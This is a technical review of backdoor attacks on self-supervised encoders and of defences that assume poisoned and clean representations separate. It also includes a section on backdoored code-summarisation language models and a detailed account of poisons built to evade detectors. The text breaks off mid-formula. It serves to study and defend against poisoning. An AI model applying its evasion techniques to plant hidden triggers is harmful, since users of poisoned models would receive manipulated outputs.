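# Backdoor attacks on self-supervised learning and the latent-separability assumption behind backdoor defences

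## Encoders, downstream classifiers and the ways a backdoor gets in

A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a machine-learning model's output when a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. The model behaves normally on every other input, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor. For example, an image classifier with a backdoor might recognise most road signs correctly but classify any stop sign with a particular sticker as a speed-limit sign. Researchers first studied backdoors in models that learn from labelled data. Many of their defences assume latent separability, which means that the examples an attacker has tampered with are separate from clean ones in the model's internal representations.

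Self-supervised learning complicates both the attack and the defence. A network first trains on unlabelled data, using a task derived from the data itself, and other people then build classifiers on what it has learned. An attacker who plants a backdoor in the first stage hopes it will reach those classifiers, even if their owners used only clean, correctly labelled data.

### Two stages of training

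In the first stage, someone with a great deal of data and computing power trains an encoder, a network f that turns an input x, such as a photograph, into a vector of numbers f(x), called the representation of x. The space of all such vectors is the latent space. In the second stage, someone else collects a modest number of labelled examples for a particular job, the downstream task, runs them through f and trains a classifier g on the resulting vectors. The deployed model is g(f(x)). The classifier receives only the vector, so it inherits the encoder's omissions and distortions.

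One encoder can serve many downstream tasks (Jia, Liu and Gong, *BadEncoder*, 2021), and large companies train and share encoders for that purpose. OpenAI's CLIP, for example, learned from 400 million image-caption pairs. People who build on the current generation of these models typically cannot inspect the pretraining data or the training procedure (Chen, Dong and colleagues, *The Platonic Defense*, 2026). Sometimes they do not even have the encoder, only access to a cloud service that accepts an image and returns its vector (Chen, Gui and colleagues, *DEFUSE*, 2026).

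### Learning without labels

Most of the attacks on encoders target contrastive learning, and the standard example of that is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, developed at Google. SimCLR takes a batch of N images and makes two altered versions, or views, of each. The alterations, called augmentations, are random crops, colour changes and blurring. Two views of the same image form a positive pair. For any such pair, the other 2(N−1) views in the batch serve as negatives. Each view passes through the encoder and then through a small extra network, the projection head, which the user throws away once training ends. The loss for a positive pair of views i and j is

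ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σ exp(s(i, k)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over every view k in the batch except i itself, and so includes j. The term s(i, k) is the cosine similarity between the projection head's outputs for views i and k: 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, −1 if they are opposed. The temperature τ is a positive constant that sets how much a difference in similarity counts. The logarithm is natural.

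The smallest possible batch has two images, say a dog and a lorry, with two views of each. The first dog view has one positive (the other dog view) and two negatives (the lorry views). If the similarities are 0.8 for the positive and 0.3 and −0.2 for the negatives, with τ = 0.5, the three exponentials are exp(1.6) = 4.953, exp(0.6) = 1.822 and exp(−0.4) = 0.670, which add up to 7.445. The loss is −log(4.953/7.445), or about 0.41. If the first lorry view's similarity to the dog view also reached 0.8, the loss would rise to 0.76. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss over all positive pairs, which pulls views of the same image together and pushes views of different images apart.

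The formula uses no class labels, yet a linear classifier on the representations of the largest SimCLR encoder reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, matching a well-known network trained with labels. Much of this performance depends on the augmentations. Chen and colleagues found colour distortion especially important. They suspected this was because crops of a single photograph tend to share their colours, so a network given crops alone could match them by colour and learn little else. A trigger that appears in both views of an image offers the same kind of shortcut.

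*Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) introduced BYOL, which trains one network to predict the representation that a second, slowly updated copy gives to another view of the same image, without using negatives. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced masked autoencoders, which hide about 75% of an image's patches and learn by reconstructing the missing pixels rather than by comparing views.

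### The supervised backdoor, and why it needs labels

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) developed the classic attack on labelled data in *BadNets*. The attacker adds the trigger to copies of some training images and mislabels them as the target class t. Training then proceeds as usual, minimising the network's error over the clean pairs (x, y) and the poisoned pairs (x*, t) together. Because the poisoned images share the trigger, the easy way to fit them is to associate the trigger with t.

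The attack worked very well when Gu and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel as the trigger and trying all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false one. The backdoored networks gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of triggered images, and their error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor. They then trained detectors for American road signs with three sticker-like triggers. Each detector classified more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs, and average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a detector without a backdoor. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow note stuck on it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

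This recipe does not work without labels. The poisoned pair (x*, t) becomes just x*, an image with a mark on it. If the attacker marks a thousand random photographs, the contrastive loss will still pull the two views of each photograph together, and the encoder may well learn to detect the mark, but nothing ties the mark to the target class. There may not be a target class yet, because the downstream user picks the classes later.

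The attacker can still choose which images to mark. Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* that poisoners of contrastive learning often add the trigger only to images that belong to the target class, so that the trigger appears together with the class's genuine features. The equivalent with labelled data is a clean-label attack, in which the attacker alters images but leaves their correct labels alone. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2022) start from the point that the attacker influences the final prediction indirectly. If the attack succeeds, triggered inputs and clean inputs of the target class become close neighbours in latent space, a condition known as entanglement. When the downstream user trains g on clean examples, g assigns that region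 to the target class and therefore classifies triggered inputs as that class, even though nobody mislabelled any data.

### Two routes into an encoder

The first route is to poison the data. The attacker puts altered images on public websites and waits for a scraper to collect them. Saha, Tejankar and colleagues studied this scenario in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), which was, as far as they knew, the first study of such attacks. The attacker does not control training and does not need to know the network's architecture or settings. In the recent formulation of *DEFUSE*, the attacker knows only that the victim uses self-supervised learning. For their 2022 attack, Li and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not know how the victim will use the encoder afterwards.

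This attacker is very weak in most respects but does need images of the target class. In their 2023 comparison, Li and colleagues assume that these images come from the same distribution as the victim's training data. That assumption is easy to meet in a laboratory, where both come from one benchmark, but someone posting photographs to the open web would have to guess the distribution.

The size of self-supervised training sets helps an attacker. Saha and colleagues cite an encoder trained on a billion public Instagram images, and point out that checking such a collection by hand would cost about as much as labelling it, an expense self-supervised learning is meant to avoid. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) accepts that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of a public dataset. But it also calls poisoning difficult to carry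 out in the real world, and the documented cases it lists involve a Microsoft chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and a malware-scanning service, none of which is a pretrained encoder.

The second route is to alter the encoder's weights and let others download the result. *DEFUSE* calls this "training manipulation"; *FIDA* (2026), a paper on attacking encoders of face images, calls it "model injection"; and NIST treats it as a form of "model poisoning". Jia and colleagues assume the attacker is either an untrustworthy provider who trains the encoder or a third party who modifies an honest provider's clean encoder and republishes it, for instance on GitHub. In both cases the attacker has a clean encoder, a set of unlabelled images (not necessarily the original pretraining data) and at least one reference image of the target class, and can change the weights freely. The attacker picks the downstream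 task and the target class in advance but cannot interfere with the downstream user's data or training. *DEFUSE* assumes a stronger attacker, who fully controls the pretraining data, the architecture and the training pipeline.

This attacker has far more power over the encoder than a poisoner does and depends on a different mistake by the victim. Jia and colleagues say their attack applies only when the customer takes an encoder from an untrusted source. The two routes are also likely to leave different traces in latent space. A poisoner gets whatever arrangement of vectors the victim's training produces, whereas someone who edits the weights can optimise that arrangement directly, including how well triggered inputs blend in with clean ones. A defence that catches one kind of backdoor may well miss the other. NIST describes robustness to poisoned models in the supply chain as "a critical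 open problem".

### How experimenters measure an attack

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. An attacker wants a high attack success rate and the same clean accuracy that an encoder without a backdoor would give, since a drop in accuracy might make the user suspicious.

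Both figures need to be compared with a baseline. CIFAR-10 is a benchmark of small photographs in ten equally common classes, so a classifier that ignores the trigger will still put about a tenth of the test images in the target class. Li and colleagues changed an older attack so that its trigger always sat in the same corner of the image. They measured a success rate of 10.5% on CIFAR-10 and 1.2% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and rightly read both as close to random guessing. A 10% rate on CIFAR-100 would be well above chance.

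The poison rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered or inserted, and it can mislead when measured only against the whole dataset. In one experiment, Saha and colleagues poisoned about 650 images in a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, which was 0.5% of the whole set but half of the images in the target class. Because the trigger has to become linked to that class, the share of the class that was poisoned may be a better measure of how much poisoning the attack needed.

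An attack's success also depends on whether the downstream user freezes the encoder or fine-tunes it. Freezing keeps every weight of f unchanged and trains only g, which takes less computation. Fine-tuning trains the whole model, so the labelled data change f as well. Users often have good reason to fine-tune, because it can raise accuracy. With SimCLR, accuracy on a dataset of car models rose from 60.0% with a frozen encoder to 92.1% after full fine-tuning, though on a dataset of flowers it rose only from 95.0% to 97.6%. For a masked autoencoder on ImageNet, He and colleagues report 73.5% frozen and 84.9% fine-tuned. A customer who receives only vectors from a cloud service cannot fine-tune the encoder.

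A frozen encoder is easier for the attacker because the corrupted weights don't change. Full fine-tuning can change all of them, but whether this removes the backdoor has to be tested, because clean labelled data contain no triggers and so don't directly train the encoder to stop responding to them.

A backdoor may not fully survive retraining even when the layers that carry it are frozen. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for American road signs, kept its image-processing layers and retrained the final layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs. The attack aimed to cause any error at all, so they measured lost accuracy rather than an attack success rate. The new network scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on triggered ones, while one built the same way from a network without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor survived but was much weaker, since their American network,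 attacked with the same aim, had classified only 1.3% of triggered signs correctly. The neurons that responded to the trigger in the American network still fired in the Swedish one. Presumably the retrained layers had no strong link from those neurons to a wrong answer because they had learned only from clean signs. A backdoored encoder therefore has to give triggered inputs representations that a classifier trained on clean data will assign to the target class.

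## How the assumption of separable representations arose

Four well-known defences, published between 2018 and 2021, rely on latent separability. They look for a gap between the representations of poisoned and clean examples with the same label. They were designed for supervised networks, and the reason for expecting a gap depends on the labels.

### Why a supervised network amplifies a trigger

Suppose an attacker adds a mark, called a trigger, to 250 photographs of aeroplanes, labels them "bird" and mixes them with 5,000 real photographs of birds. Everything in the poisoned photographs except the trigger suggests "aeroplane". Unless the network memorises each photograph, it can fit the false label only by giving the trigger enough weight to override features such as wings and engines. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, argued that training therefore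 strengthens the trigger's signal in the network's later layers, making poisoned examples easier to find there than in the pixels. Their detection method failed on raw images but worked on many of the later layers.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, found more direct evidence with traffic signs. They put a trigger on 200 training images from a single class and gave them the target label. These images made up 0.5% of the training set. The trained network then assigned the target label to 54.6% of triggered images from all classes, and to 98.7% of triggered images that belonged to no class. So the trigger alone was nearly always enough to produce the target label, and it failed mainly when a real sign competed with it.

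### A score for every training example

In the method of Tran and colleagues, the defender first trains a network on the suspect data as usual. Then, taking one class at a time, the defender runs every training example with that label through the network and records its representation rᵢ at a late layer. Subtracting the class average r̄ from each representation centres the cloud of points on zero. The defender stacks the centred vectors as the rows of a matrix and computes its top right singular vector v, which is the direction, of length one, in which the cloud is most stretched. Each example gets the score

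τᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²

which is its squared distance from the class average, measured along v. If the trigger displaces all the poisoned examples the same way, they stretch the cloud in that direction, v points along it, and they get the highest scores. The defender removes the top scorers and trains a new network from scratch on the rest.

The defender has to guess an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples, and the procedure removes 1.5 times that many. The defender also doesn't know the target class, so the procedure runs on every class and discards some clean data from each.

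### When the scores are guaranteed to work

Tran and colleagues also proved a lemma about when this works. Let ε, which is below one half, be the poisoned share of the class. Let Δ be the difference between the average clean representation and the average poisoned one, and suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. If

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

then there is a threshold t for the distance from the overall average along v such that less than a share ε of the clean examples lies beyond t and less than a share ε of the poisoned examples lies within it.

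The proof starts from the covariance of the mixed class, which is

(1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poisoned + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The first two terms describe the ordinary spread within each group and add at most σ² to the variance in any direction. The last term comes from the gap between the averages and adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² in the direction of Δ. Since v is the direction of greatest variance, the variance along v must be at least that large. Ordinary spread can account for only σ² of it, so the gap must supply the rest:

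(v · Δ)² ≥ ‖Δ‖² − σ²/(ε(1 − ε))

If the gap is large, v must therefore point mostly along Δ. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, at most a share ε of each group lies more than σ/√ε from that group's average along v. If the averages are more than twice that distance apart along v, a threshold between them can separate the groups, with at most a share ε of each on the wrong side.

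If σ = 1 and ε = 5%, the clean and poisoned averages must be √120, or about 11, apart, and the inequality above then puts them at least 9.95 apart along v. Because 95% of the class is clean, the overall average is only 0.50 from the clean average but 9.45 from the poisoned one. Chebyshev's inequality places at least 95% of each group within 4.47 of its own average. At least 95% of clean examples are therefore within 4.97 of the overall average, and at least 95% of poisoned ones are more than 4.98 from it, so a threshold between these distances puts at least 95% of each group on the correct side. At ε = 1% the averages must be √600, or about 24.5, apart, because a smaller poisoned group adds less to the variance of the data and must be further from the clean group for v to separate the two.

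The guarantee can still leave many poisoned examples in the training set. In a class of 5,000 with 250 poisoned examples, up to 237 clean examples could score above the threshold. The defender removes 375 examples. In the worst case, these would be the 237 clean examples and 138 poisoned ones, leaving 112 poisoned examples in the class.

The lemma's condition is also sufficient for separation but not necessary. In one experiment, adding mislabelled aeroplanes moved the average representation of the bird class by 6.19. If 500 aeroplanes were added, as in the paper's plots, their average was about 68 from that of the clean birds. The clean birds' spread works out at σ ≈ 17, so the lemma's condition would require a gap of about 137. Tran and colleagues still saw a clear separation in the scores.

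More importantly, the proof starts from two groups whose averages are already far apart. It does not show that training a network will separate them. That is an assumption, supported by the argument about false labels and by experiments.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Those experiments used CIFAR-10, with 250 or 500 poisoned images added to a class of 5,000. In 27 of the 36 runs that Tran and colleagues list for their main network, the method left at most one poisoned image in the training data. After retraining, the percentage of triggered images classified as the target class was always within 1.5 points of that for a network trained on clean data. The method also worked when they merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class to make the clean examples more varied.

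The weakest result came from a run with birds as the target and 250 poisoned images. The method removed 193 of the poisoned images and 182 clean ones, leaving 57 poisoned images. Yet the attack success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. Presumably 57 were too few for the network to learn the backdoor again. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found that a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 stopped working at around 64 poisoned images.

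This run also had the lowest success rate before the defence. The defence also tended to leave more poisoned images behind in other runs where the network had not fully learned the backdoor. This is expected under the amplification argument, since a weakly learned trigger produces a weak signal.

### Looking for two groups

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, looked for two groups rather than a single direction of high variance. For each label, the defender takes the outputs of the last hidden layer, compresses them to ten dimensions and runs 2-means clustering, which repeatedly assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and recomputes the centres. On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, this correctly sorted 99.97% of examples into poisoned and clean, compared with 58.6% for clustering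 the raw pixels.

The algorithm always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender needs some way to tell whether the split means anything. One option is to compare sizes, since clean classes tended to split fairly evenly. Another is the silhouette score. For a single point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster and b its average distance to the points in the other cluster. Its silhouette is

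(b − a) / max(a, b)

so a point with a = 2 and b = 5 gets 0.6. The score for the whole class is the average over its points. It approaches 1 for tight, distant clusters and is near 0 when they overlap.

Chen and colleagues found that poisoned classes scored between 0.09 and 0.33, and clean ones between 0.07 and 0.11. They suggested a cut-off between 0.10 and 0.15 but acknowledged that it would make mistakes. A class of warning signs, for example, scored 0.09 both with and without poison. They got better results by training a new network without a suspect cluster, then using it to classify the examples in that cluster. The new network mostly assigned poisoned examples to the class they originally came from.

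The silhouette score can fail completely when nobody has trained the trigger into the model. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* applied Activation Clustering to triggers found in ordinary networks.

In that 2022 paper, scores for sets with triggered images overlapped with scores for clean sets, and many clean sets scored higher. This fits the amplification argument, because those networks never had to rely on the trigger to fit a false label.

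### What SCAn and SPECTRE add

Tang and colleagues built SCAn (statistical contamination analyzer) after designing a poison that defeated Activation Clustering. SCAn draws on the other classes as well as the suspect one. It treats each representation as the sum of two parts, r = μ + e, where μ is the identity of the class and e is variation such as lighting or pose. The central assumption is that e has the same distribution in every class. The defender estimates that distribution from a small set of clean data, then asks of each class whether one identity or two would explain its representations better. The test statistic is

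J = 2 log [ P(representations | two groups) / P(representations | one group) ]

Modelling a class as two groups will generally fit at least a little better than modelling it as one, so SCAn flags only classes whose J is far above the typical value. In one test, clean data equal to 0.3% of the dataset was enough for SCAn to work. It is plausible that classes share the same variation when they are faces or road signs, which all undergo the same changes of light and angle. This is less obvious for CIFAR-10, which mixes frogs with lorries, though SCAn also did well on it.

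SPECTRE repairs a weakness in the spectral method, whose direction of greatest variance may have nothing to do with the trigger. Suppose clean bird images have a standard deviation of 10 along a direction that reflects the background and 1 along the trigger's direction. Poisoned examples make up 5% of the class and sit 11 units away along the trigger's direction. They raise the variance there from 1 to about 6.7, but the variance along the background direction is 100, so v points along the background and the scores don't pick out the poisoned examples. The lemma gives no guarantee here, because σ has to cover the widest direction, which raises the required gap to about 110.

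Hayase and colleagues address this by whitening the data, which means rescaling it so that clean examples have a variance of 1 in every direction. In the example, the background variance drops to about 1 while the variance along the trigger's direction stays at 6.7, so v now points along it. The rescaling has to use the covariance of the clean examples alone, because using the covariance of the whole class would shrink the variance along the trigger's direction to 1 as well. Since the defender can't tell which examples are clean, SPECTRE uses a robust estimator, which a small share of corrupted points can't distort much. It then scores each example over several directions, giving more weight to those with more remaining variance. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* later justified this kind of filtering theoretically in a simplified setting.

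Hayase and colleagues tested a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, with deer as the target class. With 500 poisoned images, the spectral method cut the attack success rate from 94.2% to 0.4%. With 250 it barely helped, and 88.0% of triggered images were still classified as deer. With 125 it raised the rate from 62.7% to 83.4%, because it removed clean deer images and kept the poisoned ones. SPECTRE brought the rate to 0.1% or less in all three cases. The spectral method's failure at 250 is hard to reconcile with Tran and colleagues' successes with the same number of poisoned images. The classes and triggers differed, so the top direction may be reliable for only some combinations of class and trigger.

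*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) tested all four methods on CIFAR-10 with only 150 poisoned images. The table gives the share of poisoned images each method removed for four of the older attacks, averaged over three runs.

| Trigger | Silhouette score | Spectral signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
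| Small patch | 0.47 | 98.0% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 100.0% |
| Faint picture blended over the image | 0.26 | 53.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.4% |
| Subtle pattern that varies by image | 0.39 | 63.5% | 0.0% | 91.8% | 100.0% |
| Patch on correctly labelled images | 0.40 | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100.0% |

One defence's failure is poor evidence that there is no gap between the representations of clean and poisoned images. When the trigger was a blended picture, Activation Clustering and SCAn removed none of the poisoned images, but SPECTRE removed nearly all of them from the same kind of data.

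### Spectral signatures in models of program code

Researchers have since applied the spectral method to language models for code, where the trigger may be a line that does nothing or a renamed variable. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested it on models that summarise Python functions. The attacks aimed to make the model give a fixed, reassuring summary whenever the trigger appeared. Le and colleagues tried 28 settings of the defence against each of nine attacks, which combined three kinds of trigger with poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10% of the training set. Without a defence, all nine attacks succeeded every time.

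The usual settings from earlier research, which used ten singular vectors instead of one, stopped the attack completely at a 1% poison rate but often failed at higher rates. For one trigger at 5%, the attack succeeded 100% of the time under the usual settings and 4.3% of the time under the best ones. For the same trigger at 10%, it succeeded 99.0% of the time even under the best settings. Le and colleagues count six combinations in which the usual settings were not the best, but the best settings lowered the attack success rate in only five of them.

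A defender couldn't simply adopt the best settings, because Le and colleagues found them by retraining the model and measuring the attack each time. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using many singular vectors against low poison rates and few against high ones. Their results strongly support using many at low rates. At a 1% poison rate, the average attack success rate was 10.8% with ten or more vectors and 97.8% with three or fewer. The evidence for using few at high rates is much weaker, since the difference was about six percentage points at a 5% poison rate and less than two at 10%.

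They also found that the share of poison removed was a poor guide to whether the attack would survive, and that what remained in the data predicted it better. In a test on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder, one attack still succeeded every time after filtering had left the dataset 99.9% clean. In the bird experiment, by contrast, the attack failed with 57 poisoned images left. A detector's success therefore depends partly on how few poisoned examples the attack needs.

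### The assumption and the meanings of "separable"

Qi and colleagues formally stated the premise these defences share. They consider a classifier g(f(x)) trained in the standard way on a poisoned, labelled dataset, and group the representations f(x) of all training examples by label. The latent separability assumption is that the poisoned and clean examples in the target class form separate clusters, while every other class forms a single homogeneous cluster. A defence needs both conditions, because if clean classes also split in two, the defender can't tell which class the attacker chose.

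Qi and colleagues give two explanations for the separation between poisoned and clean examples. One is the dominant trigger signal that Tran and colleagues described. The other is that the network learns the backdoor as a shortcut unrelated to the main task, and so does not have to represent the two kinds of example alike. Both explanations involve a network fitting labels. An encoder trained on unlabelled data has no false labels to fit, and the defender has no classes to sort the examples into, so the assumption needs new evidence in that setting.

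"Separable" can also mean several things, and a pair of groups may be separable in one sense and not in another.

| Sense | What has to be true | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted mean | The averages of the two groups are far apart compared with the spread within each | Distance between averages, or scores along the top singular vector |
| Two clusters | Most examples are closer to their own group than to the other | Silhouette score |
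| Linear boundary | A flat surface has nearly all poisoned examples on one side and nearly all clean ones on the other | A linear classifier trained to tell poisoned from clean |
| Local neighbourhood | The nearest neighbours of a poisoned example are mostly poisoned | Labels of the k nearest points |
| Density | Poisoned examples are packed more tightly, or more thinly, than clean ones | Distances to nearby points |

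If a class's clean examples sit in equal numbers at −10 and +10 on a line and its poisoned examples sit at 0, the two groups have the same average and no single threshold separates them, yet every poisoned example has only poisoned neighbours. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a nearest-neighbour defence against attacks that leave the labels correct.

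Qi and colleagues fitted the linear boundary with a support vector machine, a method that finds the boundary with the widest gap between two groups, using labels that marked which examples were poisoned. A defender doesn't have those labels, so a boundary may exist that no defender could find. When there are more dimensions than examples, a flat surface can usually divide the points however they are labelled, so the boundary means little unless it also works on new examples.

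Entanglement is a failure of separability in the neighbourhood sense, but a backdoor can work without it. The downstream classifier can assign triggered inputs to the target class even when they form a distinct group, well away from the clean examples.

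## Poisons designed to blend in with clean labelled data

In CIFAR-10 tests by Qi and colleagues, every older attack left a gap between poisoned and clean representations that at least one defence could detect. Qi and colleagues then tried to close this gap while controlling only a small part of the training data. Other attackers had already closed it by controlling the training process and training the network to mix the two groups, which someone who only contributes images to a dataset can't do.

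### Correctly labelled triggers as cover

The design follows from the two explanations for the gap. If the trigger's signal overwhelms everything else in the image, the attacker has to make training penalise such a strong signal. If the network learns the trigger as a shortcut unrelated to recognising birds or lorries, the attacker has to link the two tasks.

The attacker adds the trigger to images from every class, then gives some of them the target label (the payload images) and leaves the correct labels on the rest (the cover images). If the target class is "bird", one photograph of a lorry with the trigger might be labelled "bird" and another "lorry". A network that predicts "bird" whenever the trigger is present will get the second lorry wrong. Because the attacker chooses at random which images to mislabel, no simple rule fits both groups, and the network has to combine the trigger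 with other details of each image. The representation of a payload image should then keep more of the image's ordinary content.

The cover images also weaken the backdoor, since they train the network to ignore the trigger much of the time. To compensate, the attacker uses weaker triggers in the training data than at test time. The trigger in a test image is then stronger than in any cover image, which is often enough to push the test image into the target class. The attacker also varies the training triggers from image to image, so the payload images scatter in latent space instead of forming a tight cluster.

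Tang and colleagues had already used cover images in the attack that defeated Activation Clustering. Their trigger worked only on one source class, and triggered images from certain other classes kept their correct labels. The network can therefore learn a simple rule, that the trigger plus the source class means the target class. Qi and colleagues found that SPECTRE removed all of that attack's payload images, and still at least 90% when they added varied triggers.

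### The test on CIFAR-10

Qi and colleagues built two versions of their attack, one that blends a faint picture into the image and one that uses small patches. Each used 150 payload images, and the results are averages over three runs. When six older attacks used the same number of payload images, SPECTRE removed between 96.4% and 100% of the poison.

| Defence | Blended: payload removed | Blended: attack success afterwards | Patch: payload removed | Patch: attack success afterwards |
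|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5% | – | 97.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 13.3% | 62.0% | 10.0% | 93.1% |
| Activation Clustering | 0.0% | 76.0% | 0.0% | 97.5% |
| SCAn | 0.0% | 78.2% | 0.0% | 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 6.9% | 69.0% | 0.0% | 94.8% |

Clean accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the 92.0% that a network reached without poison. The silhouette score fell from between 0.26 and 0.47 for the older attacks to 0.11 for the blended version and 0.09 for the patch version. If an image's average distance to its own group is 10, its average distance to the other group would be about 19 at a score of 0.47 and about 11 at a score of 0.11.

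Qi and colleagues trained networks with and without augmentation and reported whichever result was better for the defence. The new attacks put more triggered images into the dataset than the older ones, because they add cover images to the payload. Raising the older attacks to 300 poisoned images each still did not hide them, and SPECTRE removed at least 98.7% of those images.

They also took the blended attack apart to see which components mattered.

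| Version of the blended attack | Payload SPECTRE removed | Success before defence | Success after defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 96.4% | 89.0% | 5.7% |
| With cover images only | 28.0% | 52.1% | 32.5% |
| With weaker, varied training triggers only | 67.3% | 89.0% | 9.1% |
| With both | 6.9% | 76.5% | 69.0% |

The cover images did more than the varied triggers to hide the payload, but used alone they made the attack much weaker. Using less poison was a poor substitute for either technique. When Qi and colleagues cut the original blended attack to 50 poisoned images, SPECTRE still removed 84.0% of them.

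### What the defences could still have found

A low removal rate doesn't prove that the two groups have merged, as Activation Clustering's failures on older attacks showed. SPECTRE's 0% rates don't prove it either, because in these tests it removed images only from the class it rated most suspicious. If it chose the wrong class, it removed none of the poison, however visible the poison was in the right one. When Qi and colleagues switched to VGG-16, a different network, SPECTRE removed no poison from either new attack, but the older spectral method, which removes images from every class, caught 59.3% of the blended payload and 53.3% of the patch payload.

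Some signal probably remained in the main test as well. Discarding about 4.5% of the dataset at random would have caught roughly 4.5% of the payload. The spectral method discarded that much and caught two to three times as much of the payload, but this was still far too little to stop the attack.

Qi and colleagues tested the separation more directly by fitting a linear boundary using labels that marked the poisoned images. The poisoned and clean groups were much closer together than in the older attacks, but their distances from the boundary still differed. With about 5,000 target-class images in a 64-dimensional latent space, a linear boundary would not separate the groups automatically. But this one was fitted to only 150 poisoned images and apparently evaluated on the same images, so it will tend to overstate the difference. Qi and colleagues left open whether an attacker who controls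 only data could remove the difference entirely.

The attack also needs the right amount of poison. With 50 payload images, the blended version succeeded only 18.1% of the time even without a defence, though the patch version reached 75.1%. With about 1,000, both became much easier to detect, because the trigger appeared in so many training images that the network learned a strong signal for it despite the cover images. Adding more cover images hid the blended payload from SPECTRE completely but eventually reduced the success rate before defence to 56.5%.

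Results on other datasets were mixed. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, SPECTRE removed all of the poison from two older attacks and none from the new ones, much as on CIFAR-10. On GTSRB, a dataset of German road signs, it removed none from the new attacks or from three of the four older ones, so its failure on the new attacks is weak evidence that their design defeated it. The spectral method removed 43.0% of the blended payload and 74.4% of the patch payload on GTSRB.

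Qi and colleagues therefore refuted the claim that clustering reliably exposes poisoned training data, but they did not show that poisoned and clean representations become indistinguishable in every sense. Some defences that don't rely on clustering still worked, at least partly. Neural Cleanse, which is designed to reconstruct the trigger and then train the network to ignore it, cut the patch version's success rate to 2.2% but left the blended version's at 72.4%.

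### Why every defence needs an assumption

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argued in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no defence can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without some assumption about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained classifier then leaned towards "cat" when they added a hat to other images. A dataset in which many cats happened to wear hats could produce the same behaviour without any poisoning. ImageNet has a natural equivalent, since adding a tennis ball to an unrelated image can make a classifier predict "tennis ball".

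On this view, latent separability is one of several assumptions a defence can make, and each can fail in different cases. Defences that expect a small trigger can miss a large one, such as a hat, and those that expect poisoned examples to reduce accuracy on clean data can miss clean-label attacks. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) relies on the more recent assumption that a trigger's features are more likely to lie in directions orthogonal to the target class's own features.

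Khaddaj and colleagues proposed assuming instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let g(k) be a model's average output on examples with a given feature after training on exactly k other examples that have it, where "output" means the model's margin in favour of the example's label. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

which is how much one more such example helps. The reasoning is that a model trained without poison should do badly on triggered examples with the attacker's label, and a successfully poisoned one should do well. Somewhere between zero poisoned examples and the full number, then, g must rise steeply.

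The argument guarantees a steep rise at some k, but the detection method works only if the rise occurs at the k it measures. To estimate strengths on CIFAR-10, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models for each attack, each on a random half of the data. Their estimates distinguished poisoned from clean examples very well in seven of eight cases. In the eighth, 5% of the dataset was poisoned, so a random half still contained about 1,250 poisoned images. That was enough for the model to learn the backdoor fully, so one more poisoned image made no difference. Training on 30% of the data instead fixed the problem.

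The defence based on these estimates worked in all eight cases, with accuracy on triggered images between 83% and 85%, close to that on clean images. But the eight attacks did not include Qi and colleagues' design, in which the training triggers are deliberately weak and often come with correct labels. This could violate the defence's assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set, even if the full-strength trigger works well at test time.

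### Measuring dominance instead of distance

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *BARBIE*, kept latent separability but changed how to measure it. They inspect a finished model rather than a dataset. Cut the network at a middle layer, and let v_b and v_k be representations at that layer that the rest of the network assigns to classes b and k. The relative competition score from b to k is the smallest β for which the rest of the network assigns the mixture

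(1 − β)v_b + βv_k

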